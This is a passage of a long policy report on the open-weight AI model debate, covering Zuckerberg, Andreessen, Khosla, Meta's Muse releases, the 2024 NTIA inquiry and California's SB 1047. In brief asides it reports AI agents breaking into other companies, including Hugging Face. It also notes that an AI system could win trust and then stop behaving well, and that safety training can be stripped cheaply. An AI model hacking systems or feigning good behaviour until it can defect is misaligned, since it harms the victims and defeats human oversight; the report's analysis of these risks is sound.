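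That is why the 2024 essay is weak evidence of conviction. It is also less absolute than its title suggests. Nolan reports that in a podcast interview the same year, Zuckerberg said it might not be safe to publish a model if AI's abilities changed significantly. So even at his most enthusiastic, he supported release only up to a threshold he had not specified.

### What Andreessen wanted

Marc Andreessen set no limits on the release of model weights. In June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which ended with a plan. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, the plan was for AI companies large and small to build aggressively without government interference, and for open-source AI to spread without barriers. Government and business would use AI to defend against the risks, and the West would aim for global dominance.

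He had two main arguments for it. One was that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, with no desires of its own, so the fear that it will decide to kill everyone rests on a category error. Many safety advocates would answer that a system can pursue a badly specified goal without human-like desires, and that owners don't control a program they can't reliably steer.

Andreessen also compared the motives of people calling for AI regulation to those of Prohibition's supporters in America. Baptists supported Prohibition because they sincerely thought alcohol was harmful, and bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen cast safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives who ask for regulation as the bootleggers, since licences would protect their companies from start-ups and open models. This may describe some executives accurately,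 but the safety campaigners could still be right about the danger. The bootlegger label also fits a16z rather well, because it invests in companies that need free models and so has a financial interest in the law too.

Andreessen conceded that AI would make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things, but he argued that most of those things are already illegal and that defenders should use AI too. He thought it was too late to restrict the technology, because anyone can learn how it works from free courses and stopping its spread would take totalitarian policing. Zvi Mowshowitz also fears such policing, but he expects it to follow from the release of dangerous models. Which risk is greater depends on how dangerous the models are.

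Andreessen's October 2023 manifesto was about technology in general and added little on open model weights. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) objected that he ignored or belittled evidence of the harm technologies had done.

The firm's later policy papers shifted from arguing that AI would save the world to arguing for the protection of start-ups. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (July 2024), Andreessen and his co-founder Ben Horowitz described bad government policy as the main threat to small technology companies. That November they joined Microsoft's leaders in a statement asking regulators to concentrate on how people misuse AI. Their best argument concerns fixed costs. A $2 million safety test would use up a fifth of the money of a start-up that has raised $10 million, while Google would barely notice the expense. This is a good reason to exempt small developers,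 which is different from exempting large models. The two sides had fought over that distinction earlier in 2024, in the debate over California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

### Freedom to build and the firm's investments

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in companies that publish weights, including Mistral, whose December 2023 funding round it led, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. Many other start-ups it might back use free models because they can't afford to train their own. A law restricting open models would raise costs for these start-ups and take away the product of the companies that publish weights.

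But Andreessen Horowitz also owns part of OpenAI. According to Garfinkle (2024), in *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future*, the firm bought shares from existing holders. When Andreessen argues for free competitors to OpenAI, he is arguing against one of his own investments. This counts only slightly in favour of his sincerity, because the stake is a small part of a large portfolio and a venture firm generally gains more from hundreds of new companies than from one established one.

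Andreessen's principle was also easier to keep than Zuckerberg's. Andreessen defended the freedom to publish weights, and a16z's shares in OpenAI do not contradict that, since OpenAI is free not to publish. Zuckerberg wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future", so a decision by Meta to keep its models closed would be hard to reconcile with his claim.

Andreessen Horowitz has not changed its position. *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) summarises a July 2026 interview on the a16z podcast in which Horowitz defended open models as critical for security, innovation and competition, and discussed China's part in producing them. By then the strongest open models were mostly Chinese, but this made no difference to start-ups looking for a cheap model to build on. The record doesn't show what the firm would say if open models began to hurt most of its companies.

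### Khosla against Andreessen

In March 2024 Andreessen argued publicly with Vinod Khosla, another venture capitalist. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, partly for abandoning open release, and Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, posted a message supporting the company. Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source".

*Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reproduces much of what followed. Khosla asked whether Andreessen would open source the Manhattan Project. Khosla said AI mattered more for national security and that America was in a "tech economic war with China" that it had to win.

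Andreessen wrote that if AI were like nuclear weapons, OpenAI would need security clearances, constant surveillance of its staff and armed guards around the clock. He compared its actual security to Swiss cheese and assumed that China was downloading every American laboratory's research each night. He then called all of this absurd, because AI "isn't nukes, it's math", and said that companies, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to work on it.

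Khosla agreed that the best laboratories needed stronger security, with government help, but still thought their work should stay closed. He considered enemy states a far bigger danger than AI itself, so he thought the most advanced AI "should not be slowed".

Khosla therefore wanted models closed for an accelerationist reason. He feared that America would lose the AI race unless it kept the weights at home. The two men both wanted AI built quickly, but on open weights Khosla was closer to Holly Elmore, who wanted the race stopped. When Meta's Yann LeCun joined in, he similarly wrote that some people lobbying against open source invoked military and economic security, while others invoked what he called the fantasy of existential risk.

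Khosla's financial interest would explain his position as well as patriotism would, because OpenAI is worth more if it stays closed. His history suggests patriotism, though. Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*, credits him with pioneering open-source software as a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, so he has no general dislike of openness. A few days of argument on social media can't show which motive decided his position.

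### Meta closes its best model

Meta kept publishing weights for about nine months after Zuckerberg's essay. Senators had asked in 2023 whether it had a rule for keeping a model private, and in February 2025 it published one in its *Frontier AI Framework*. If tests showed that a model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, Meta would restrict it to a small internal group until it had reduced the risk. If a model would uniquely enable such an attack, Meta would stop developing it.

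The prediction that Llama would lead the industry failed. Llama 4 was poorly received when it came out in April 2025, and that summer Meta reorganised its AI work into an expensive new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In a letter published on 30 July, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases.

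On an earnings call the same day, he told investors that his thinking had not changed much, since Meta had never published everything. He also said that some models had become too large for most people to run, and wondered whether sharing those would mainly help competitors. In 2024 he had said that publishing gave away very little.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new group, and kept its weights private. The explanation Zuckerberg gave in August was organisational, although the framework and the letter would have made a safety threshold the natural justification. He wrote that Meta would resume publishing some models "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running". A new group may well want to get a product working before it supports outsiders, but the same could be said of any company that keeps its weights private. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds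 that the plan to resume had been public since April, which makes the closure look more like a delay than a change of principle.

### Why he reopened

Zuckerberg announced Meta's return to open weights on 10 August 2026 in a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, note that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days earlier.

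The essay's main idea is a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, Zuckerberg wrote, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argued that one person with a superhuman hacking system could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the world would repair its software faster. He cited Hugging Face's use of an open model against its attackers.

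The argument applied to an AI takeover is that many systems with different owners would keep one another in check. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Andreessen would agree with nearly all of this. A safety advocate would object that the argument assumes each agent serves its owner, and getting agents to do that is the alignment problem. Zuckerberg replies that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people are using them, alignment must already be solved. That does not follow, because a system can win people's trust by behaving well and then stop once it has a reason to.

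Zuckerberg was more tentative about biology. He wrote that there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is, and that if harmful cases begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". In the meantime he would control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of new treatments. Scott Alexander also expects governments to act after a first attack, but unlike Zuckerberg, he gives a reason to think that attack will be small. Models already published would also remain available while the strategy changed.

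Other parts of the essay served Meta as a company that had fallen behind. Zuckerberg defended distillation, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and asked for fewer American restrictions on training data. A trailing laboratory can learn more from its rivals' outputs than they can from its own. Meta was somewhat consistent on this, since Llama 3.1's licence let developers use the model's outputs to improve other models.

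### Two open models and a closed one

Meta released Muse Glimmer with the August essay. The model has 30 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as the largest Llama 3.1, and runs on a computer with one graphics card. Davison (2026) reports in *Meta launches open AI model* that Meta used the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and sell the model with very few conditions. Zuckerberg could say he had returned to openness, though he was giving away little that his largest rivals would want.

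The bigger concession came on 15 October, when Meta published Muse Spark Open, a version of Muse Spark 1.2 with 816 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the company added extra safety training because downloaded copies run outside its controls, and that the model met its thresholds for release. In August Zuckerberg had promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. There was no government check on this process. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reported, from two unnamed sources, that the Trump administration had told developers it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests.

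The licence is more restrictive than Glimmer's. It has what Meta calls limited commercial terms, which let "many developers" use the model for free. Llama 2's licence had similar restrictions, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, said they meant the model was not open source.

Meta's most capable models, called Muse Wonder, are still closed, and customers can use them only through Meta's programming interface, according to Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). In Meta's test results, reported in the same article, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a coding test against 85 for Moonshot's Kimi K3, but did better than Kimi on a test of choosing and using tools. If those results hold up, the release added little coding risk beyond that of the best open model already available. The release also lost Meta few customers, since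 anyone who wanted a strong free model for programming could already download a better one. The safety and business arguments both supported this release, so it can't show which one persuaded Meta.

### Does openness entrench large companies?

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West think the debate between open and closed models overlooks who gains from both. Whittaker is president of the messaging service Signal, and West helps run the AI Now Institute. Their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)* argued that publishing a model leaves the most concentrated parts of the industry as they were. A developer with free weights still needs chips, data centres, huge datasets and low-paid workers to label data, and a handful of companies control most of these. Even the most open models, with published data and code, don't change that.

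They also argued that large firms use openness to shape the market. Meta created PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models. When outsiders write new methods in PyTorch, Meta can put them straight into its own products. Meta also gains politically, because it can present rules on its models as an attack on students and hobbyists.

Muse Spark Open illustrates the first point. Developers can download it from the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, and many will pay those companies to run it. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) explains how to retrain the model with PyTorch tools, although Meta handed PyTorch to the non-profit Linux Foundation in 2022 and no longer controls it alone.

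The reply is that users can gain control even when large companies gain money. A clinic with its own copy of Llama can keep patients' records in the building, and its copy still worked after Meta made its next model closed in April 2026. Customers of a closed service don't have that protection. Two desktop computers can hold all of Muse Spark Open, so some users don't need a cloud company, although the pair costs far more than most people would spend.

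Both sides are right, because the clinic controls the model it has but Meta decides whether to release a better one. For about sixteen months after Llama 4, Meta released no new open language model, so people who had built on Llama could only wait or switch to another developer's. Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that openness frees developers from dependence on a single supplier, but they still depended on Meta for improved versions of Llama.

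The critics' case is stronger against Zuckerberg's 2026 argument than against Llama, because what he calls personal superintelligence will reach most people as a service that runs on Meta's computers. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* welcomes the aim of spreading power but objects that "access is not power", because using an agent supplied by a huge platform doesn't give people personal control over AI. Zuckerberg promises a private mode that even Meta can't read, but Meta could still change or withdraw the agent.

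### Which arguments survived

In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta didn't sell access to its models. By 2026 it was offering its best ones through a programming interface and planned to charge people who wanted more computing power. His commercial argument for openness no longer applied to these models, and Meta kept them closed. The argument about Apple no longer required openness either, because a company that owns a strong model doesn't depend on a competitor's, whether or not it publishes the weights.

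His stated support for open source weakened over the same period. He called it "necessary" in 2024, but in August 2026 he called it "a positive and important force" and said Meta would release "some" models. He was still just as worried about concentrated power, but he now proposed to spread power mainly by giving people access to Meta's services.

Meta kept the idea of a safety threshold and made it more formal, moving from a remark on a podcast to written criteria and a role for the board. So far the threshold has constrained Meta little. When Zuckerberg gave his reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed, he did not say that it had crossed the threshold.

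Zuckerberg's view on China is the best evidence that he means some of what he says. In the August essay he supported export controls on chips but opposed restricting foreign open models. Meta was then two months from releasing Muse Spark Open, and a ban on Chinese weights would have removed Kimi K3 and made Meta's model the strongest that American developers could legally download. He may have judged that a law against Chinese weights would soon reach American ones, in which case he was still acting out of longer-term self-interest. But Khosla, an investor who wants to beat China, had already argued for closing models, and Zuckerberg did not join him in opposing Chinese ones even though he had a commercial reason to.

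## What did the US government's 2024 inquiry into open weights conclude?

In 2024 the US government asked the public whether it should restrict open weights, and concluded that it should not do so yet. Officials found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so they recommended monitoring the risks and keeping the option to act. The inquiry is also a useful record of positions because companies, safety groups and campaigners answered the same questions within about a month, whereas Zuckerberg and Andreessen chose when to speak and which questions to address.

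### The order and its questions

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 required the Secretary of Commerce to consult the public about models with "widely available" weights, then report to the president on their risks and benefits and on possible rules. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, carried out this work.

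The task covered only dual-use foundation models, as defined in the order. These had at least tens of billions of weights, were useful for many purposes, and were good, or easy to make good, at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, because users might get around them.

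NTIA treated models with fewer than 10 billion weights as outside the definition. The largest version of Stable Diffusion has about 3 billion, so this limit left out the image generators people use to make fake sexual pictures, a harm for which Kapoor and his coauthors had found considerable marginal risk. NTIA discussed these generators anyway. The limit also excluded Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3, although on a number of tests it beat the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, which was large enough to be included.

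The Federal Register's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published on 26 February, asked for public comment on nine questions by 27 March. NTIA asked how many people must hold a model's weights before the weights count as "widely available", and how long open models take to match closed ones. It asked about the benefits of open weights, and how their risks compare with those of closed models and other software. It also asked whether anyone can regain control of weights after release, whether sites such as Hugging Face should refuse models that fail safety standards, and whether the computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models need attention.

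NTIA counted 332 replies in its final report. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362.

### Agreement on how to measure the danger

The inquiry's report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), quotes 17 comments in favour of judging open weights by marginal risk. Meta, which publishes model weights, wanted the agency to compare open models with closed ones and with older technology. Stanford and Princeton researchers proposed the same comparison (Stanford HAI, 2024), and Microsoft (2024) and Mozilla also asked for a focus on marginal risk. So did the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on preventing pandemics and worries about engineered viruses.

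Johns Hopkins drew attention to Evo, an open model that works with DNA. Less than a month after its release, someone had retrained it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. Johns Hopkins concluded that a developer's decision to leave out dangerous abilities is "far from final". Those viruses are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them, so the example shows that retraining is easy but doesn't show that it was harmful in this case.

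The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, agreed that marginal risk was the right measure, but wanted NTIA to also consider smaller models that carry similar risks and would be much harder, perhaps impossible, to stop from spreading. The more of these smaller models there are, the less a government gains by restricting a large one. Both sides could therefore accept marginal risk as the measure and still expect it to support their own position.

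Google and the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, also both asked NTIA to treat openness as a range rather than a choice between open and closed. For example, a developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or publish them but keep the training data private. This described Google's own business, since it sells closed models and also publishes smaller open ones. The Future of Life Institute put more stress on the different risks and benefits of each level of access, and referred to systems "claimed to be" open.

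### Where commenters would put the limit

The commenters differed more over what the government should do. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, opposed any limits. It compared open models with encryption, which also has peaceful and dangerous uses, and argued that restrictions would slow innovation and make America less competitive without reducing the risk. It also wanted the US to defend open models abroad.

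Databricks, a data company that Andreessen Horowitz had backed since 2013, thought the government should allow open weights "even at the frontier level". It released its own large open model, DBRX, on the day comments closed. Its position was close to Andreessen's, but its stated reason was that the benefits substantially outweighed the marginal risks. The same reasoning would support a limit if the risks were shown to have grown.

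Several industry comments similarly left room for later restrictions. GitHub wrote that the evidence available "today" did not justify government restrictions. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, wanted officials to consider specific policies only as they came to understand the marginal risk better. Meta's request for a marginal risk test is also consistent with conditional release, as is Zuckerberg's podcast remark that year about models that might be unsafe to publish. But a company that names no threshold can support conditional release without ever having to withhold a model.

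The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), a joint letter drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that open models make it easier for start-ups and small businesses to build AI, and help scientists because they are cheaper and easier to adapt. It also promoted marginal risk assessment, which places it with Meta's comment, between no limits and conditional release. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, posted the same letter on its website as *Coalition Letter*, which shows that support for openness extended beyond the AI industry and its usual critics.

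OpenAI took the clearest conditional position of any company. In its comment, OpenAI (2024) proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should test them for catastrophic risk and reduce any high risk before release, whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access. Cheaper models would be exempt, because testing could use up a large part of a small developer's budget and the models seemed unlikely to pose such risks.

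OpenAI added that tests of an open model should cover changes a malicious user could make, which is how it tested gpt-oss the following year. It also said that if a model proved severely dangerous, reducing the risk might depend on first strengthening defences elsewhere in society, for instance by giving power grid operators early access or improving the screening of DNA orders. Sam Marks had proposed much the same thing in 2023 and made the same comparison to security research.

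OpenAI, which sells closed models, argued for them in its comment. It had recently worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and pointed out that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own computers. That is a real advantage of closed models, but the exemption for cheap models is a weakness. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million. The figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, but it suggests that a capable open model could fall below a threshold based on cost.

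The safety groups' demands covered a similar range. The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) asked the government to get better at predicting when highly capable AI will arrive, and to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. This is conditional release, and it is close to OpenAI's proposal. The two differ mainly on enforcement. The Center for AI Policy wanted the government to prevent dangerous releases, while OpenAI wanted developers to assess models and praised the voluntary approach of the government's new AI Safety Institute.

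Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, would also have allowed some releases, but only where developers were confident of causing no significant harm. The Transformative Futures Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, came closest to the position that no frontier model weights should be released. It argued that developers could spread most of the benefits by offering models through an API, where they can still block misuse. On the other side, MLCommons, an industry consortium with its own AI safety working group, argued that developers must remain free to publish weights for the sake of safety across the field.

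Some in industry and think tanks supported having no limits on open weights, but none of these safety groups did, as the idea of two camps would predict. The middle position had many more supporters, and they were a much more mixed group that included both OpenAI and the Center for AI Policy.

### How long commenters thought the lag was

Views on how far open models lag the frontier did not divide by camp either. The Center for AI Policy used test scores to estimate a lag of about a year and a half. Stability AI, which published open models, thought the gap was closing. It estimated that an open model had taken about 28 months to approach GPT-2 but about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Unlearn.AI, a company that uses AI in medical trials, put the lag at six months to a year, and Meta said nobody could give a general estimate. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, thought rising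 costs and growing secrecy might lengthen the lag.

The safety group gave the longest estimate of the lag, even though a short lag would have made the safety case more urgent. Stability AI made open models, so it had an obvious reason to stress how quickly they were catching up. Later estimates mostly support the shorter figures.

### What counted as marginal risk

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. It counted a risk or benefit of open weights as marginal only if it met three conditions:

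1. It is larger for open models than for closed ones.
2. It is larger for these models than for smaller AI models or other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future open models and goes beyond what models already released make possible.

A new open model's ability to write convincing phishing emails would fail the first condition if closed models can write them just as readily, and the third if last year's open models already could. NTIA applied the third condition only when considering whether to restrict weights, because nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded.

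The third condition is open to the problem of small steps that OpenAI's researchers later described. NTIA seems to have seen part of this problem, since it warned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another equally unsafe one. But it gave no rule for adding up the small steps.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave people more help with weapons than information already on the internet did. It thought future models might, particularly if developers trained them on specialised data or improved their reasoning over many steps. It considered the added danger from hacking unclear, and thought phishing might be the biggest near-term problem. It cited a report that criminals had used Llama 2 to help build a tool for stealing employees' login details, and researchers who had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than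 $200.

NTIA said little about loss of human control, although the executive order listed it among the dangers. It called the risk "as-yet speculative" and noted that the AI agents of 2024 could not reliably carry out complex tasks on their own. It declined to discuss the question in depth because researchers were only beginning to build capable agents. That was a fair description of agents at the time, although OpenAI's agents went on to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. NTIA's decision left the danger that matters most to many safety advocates out of the government's conclusions on open weights.

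NTIA also doubted some of the claims companies make for openness. It thought open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition among developers of the most advanced models, because so few companies can afford the computing power. In its view, open weights could even make the industry look more competitive than it is. Widder, Whittaker and West had made the same criticism a year earlier. NTIA expected more benefit for businesses that build products on open models.

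### Three options

NTIA considered three policies. The first was to restrict the weights of some models, through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. Restrictions might keep a model trained on biological data away from terrorists, or slow rival countries. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's design and training process to build models of similar performance. But restrictions would hamper safety research and could drive investment abroad, and they would do little if other countries kept publishing models. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software.

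The second option was to monitor models continuously and build the government's ability to respond. NTIA acknowledged that this would cost money and might force companies to hand over confidential information. The third was to leave developers alone or promote openness through subsidies and government purchasing. This would burden developers least, but NTIA thought it would leave the government less able to understand new risks.

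NTIA recommended that the government not restrict "the wide availability of model weights" for now, but keep the option to restrict some classes of model later. One of its reasons for waiting was that a ban would cut off the research that might show whether a ban was needed.

In this report's terms, NTIA's position is conditional release. Nobody got everything they asked for. The Center for Data Innovation avoided restrictions, but NTIA did not rule them out for the future. The Center for AI Policy got its first request, monitoring, but not the limits it also wanted. MIRI wanted developers to bear the burden of proof, but NTIA placed it on those who want to stop them.

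NTIA put a heavy burden on the case for restrictions. It thought the government should consider them once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits, whereas someone who simply weighed the two would stop supporting release when they were equal. In the earlier example, Ana put the benefit of a model with capability *c* at 10*c* and its risk at *c*², so she supported release until *c* = 10. If "substantially" meant that the risk had to be twice the benefit, the limit would rise to *c* = 20.

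### Collect, evaluate, act

The monitoring plan had three steps. First, the government would collect evidence by encouraging audits of advanced models, and requiring them where it had the power. It would test closed models in particular, because what the best closed models can do is a fairly good guide to what open ones will do later. For each danger, officials would choose warning signs to track, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses.

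In the second step, the government would compare the evidence with the thresholds. NTIA wanted it to track the frontier lag, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway" because it is the time left to act before an ability becomes available to everyone. The government would also need more expert staff and better ways than size alone to decide which models to watch. NTIA said the government could not yet monitor or respond effectively to many of the risks.

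The third step was to act if a danger crossed its threshold. Officials might restrict weights, but NTIA thought other measures would often work better, such as controlling dangerous materials, improving spam filters or helping victims.

An appendix illustrated the method using weapons as an example. Officials would ask how much training someone needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to get. The example grid below lists possible responses. "Models" means restricting open weights and access to closed models, "materials" means restricting the ingredients, and "retraining" means controls on how customers can retrain closed models through an API.

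| Where the materials come from | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | models, materials or retraining | models, materials or retraining | models, materials or retraining | materials or retraining |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | models, materials or retraining | models, materials or retraining | models or materials | materials |
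| Specialist supplier, light legal burden | models, materials or retraining | models, materials or retraining | models or materials | nothing |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | models | models | nothing | nothing |

NTIA meant the grid to show how officials might decide, not to set policy. Still, it is one of the most concrete versions of conditional release in the debate. The column for people with doctorates never includes restricting models, presumably because those people need a model's help least. If the materials are already heavily regulated and an average person can still make the weapon, restricting models is the only response left.

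The grid also shows why later tests mattered. The beginners in OpenAI's definition of High biology risk belong in the two left-hand columns, where every cell includes restrictions on models among the possible responses. OpenAI's threshold is lower than the one in NTIA's example, in which the person succeeds in making the weapon. Still, an open model at that level is the sort of case for which officials would have needed a completed grid.

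### Evidence that arrives too late

The plan depends on the government detecting dangers before the release of an open model makes them permanent, and NTIA was not confident that it could. NTIA conceded that its report gave "relatively little insight" into future releases, because most research covers models already released. It warned that unless monitoring improved, any evidence that would justify limits "might arise only after those AI models, closed or open, have been released".

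If the dangerous ability appears in a closed model first, officials have until open models catch up to respond. That might have been enough time in 2024, when the Center for AI Policy put the lag at 18 months. NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the executive order to the final report, and it produced recommendations, not rules. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 estimate for cyber skills implies that open models would catch up before an inquiry of that length ended.

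Closed models may also give unreliable warning of what open models will be able to do. A closed model's owner can test it with all its safeguards removed, but an outsider might later retrain an open model on data the owner never used, as happened with Evo. If an open developer reaches some ability first, closed models give no warning. NTIA sensibly proposed setting the thresholds and preparing the responses in advance. If that work is done, the government would be able to decide faster than through a nine-month inquiry.

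### After the order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not cancel NTIA's report, which the agency had already delivered, but it removed much of what the monitoring plan relied on. The order had required companies training the largest models to share their safety test results with the government, which would have supplied evidence for the plan's first step. No agency seems to have published the risks, warning signs and thresholds that NTIA recommended.

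Some of the testing continued. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and that September the center published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's open models less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The evaluation resembled NTIA's second step but put more emphasis on competition with China.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It encouraged open-source and open-weight models, arguing that start-ups can use them without depending on a closed provider, that businesses and governments can use them with data too sensitive to send elsewhere, and that academics need them for research. It also called for America to have leading open models "founded on American values", because such models could become global standards. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their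 models and promised them a supportive environment, including easier access to computing power for start-ups and academics.

This was NTIA's third option, which it had rejected a year earlier. But policy shifted less than the change of president suggests. NTIA had also recommended subsidies for open models and praised the national computing programme for researchers that the Action Plan supported. Neither administration wanted restrictions at the time, though Biden's officials would have kept the power to restrict weights and Trump's plan set no threshold for using it. The Action Plan also gave NTIA the new job of bringing people together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

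To address the dangers, the Action Plan called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. OpenAI had also asked NTIA for better screening, and NTIA preferred controls of this kind, among other alternatives, to restricting weights.

By August 2026 the government was testing the strongest models under a voluntary programme that excluded open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told leading American companies on 4 August that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, adds that American open models were reportedly exempt as well. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber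 director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

Testing only closed models would make some sense under NTIA's plan, since risks usually appear in closed models first. But the plan also required officials to track how close open models were to closed ones and what people could modify them to do. The August exemption leaves that work to developers and outside researchers. Anthropic's Amodei wants compulsory government reviews of both open and closed models. His proposal would cover the same models as OpenAI's 2024 proposal but take the decision away from the developer.

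The Business Software Alliance told NTIA in 2024 that policy should wait for a better understanding of marginal risk. In December 2026 it was still asking lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Models had become more capable in those two and a half years, but without agreed risk thresholds, nobody could show that policymakers had waited long enough.

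## Where have AI safety bills and open weights come into conflict?

NTIA advised the federal government to wait, but California's legislature went ahead. In February 2024, the month NTIA published its questions, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophe. The bill did not ban open weights, but their supporters spent much of that year campaigning against it.

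AI safety bills have repeatedly conflicted with open weights when they require developers to control models after release. A law might, for example, require every developer of a large model to be able to switch it off. Anthropic could comply by shutting down its servers, but Moonshot cannot shut down copies of Kimi K3 that other people have downloaded. If the requirement covers every copy, it effectively bans open release of the models the law applies to. Requirements to monitor how people use a model, block certain users or recall a faulty version have the same effect.

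Legislators can exempt open models, but that leaves out the models that are hardest to control, and a company could escape the rules by publishing its weights. They can instead limit a developer's duty to the copies it controls. Developers can comply with that, but the law would not cover copies of a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### California's SB 1047

The original SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model. This covered copies and derived versions, and the bill did not clearly limit the duty to computers the developer controlled. In June 2024 Wiener narrowed it to models and derivatives under the developer's control. Under the amended bill, a company that published weights would have had to be able to shut down only its own copies.

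The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) at a computing cost above $100 million. Nobody had yet published the weights of a model that large. Meta's biggest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well under half the threshold.

Responsibility for what other people did with a model was harder to settle. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not have released the model if the risk was unreasonable. These duties extended to derivatives, including copies that strangers had retrained. By August the bill had limited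 the developer's responsibility for derivatives. Anyone who retrained a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would become the developer of the new version and take over responsibility for it.

Suppose a company spent $150 million on computing to train a model and published the weights, and a criminal gang then spent $2 million retraining it to black out a city. The gang's version would still have counted as the company's derivative. If the company had not taken reasonable care, California could have sought damages plus a penalty of up to 10% of the training cost, or $15 million, for a first violation. If the gang had instead spent $40 million and exceeded the limit on computing operations, the gang would have counted as the developer.

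A court would probably have given little weight to refusal training that people can easily undo. A developer releasing open weights would have needed evidence that its model could not cause serious harm even after retraining, which is roughly what OpenAI later tried to show for gpt-oss. The final version of SB 1047 would therefore have made release conditional. Developers could still have published large models, but they would have had to withhold dangerous ones or risk a lawsuit.

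### Who supported it and who opposed it

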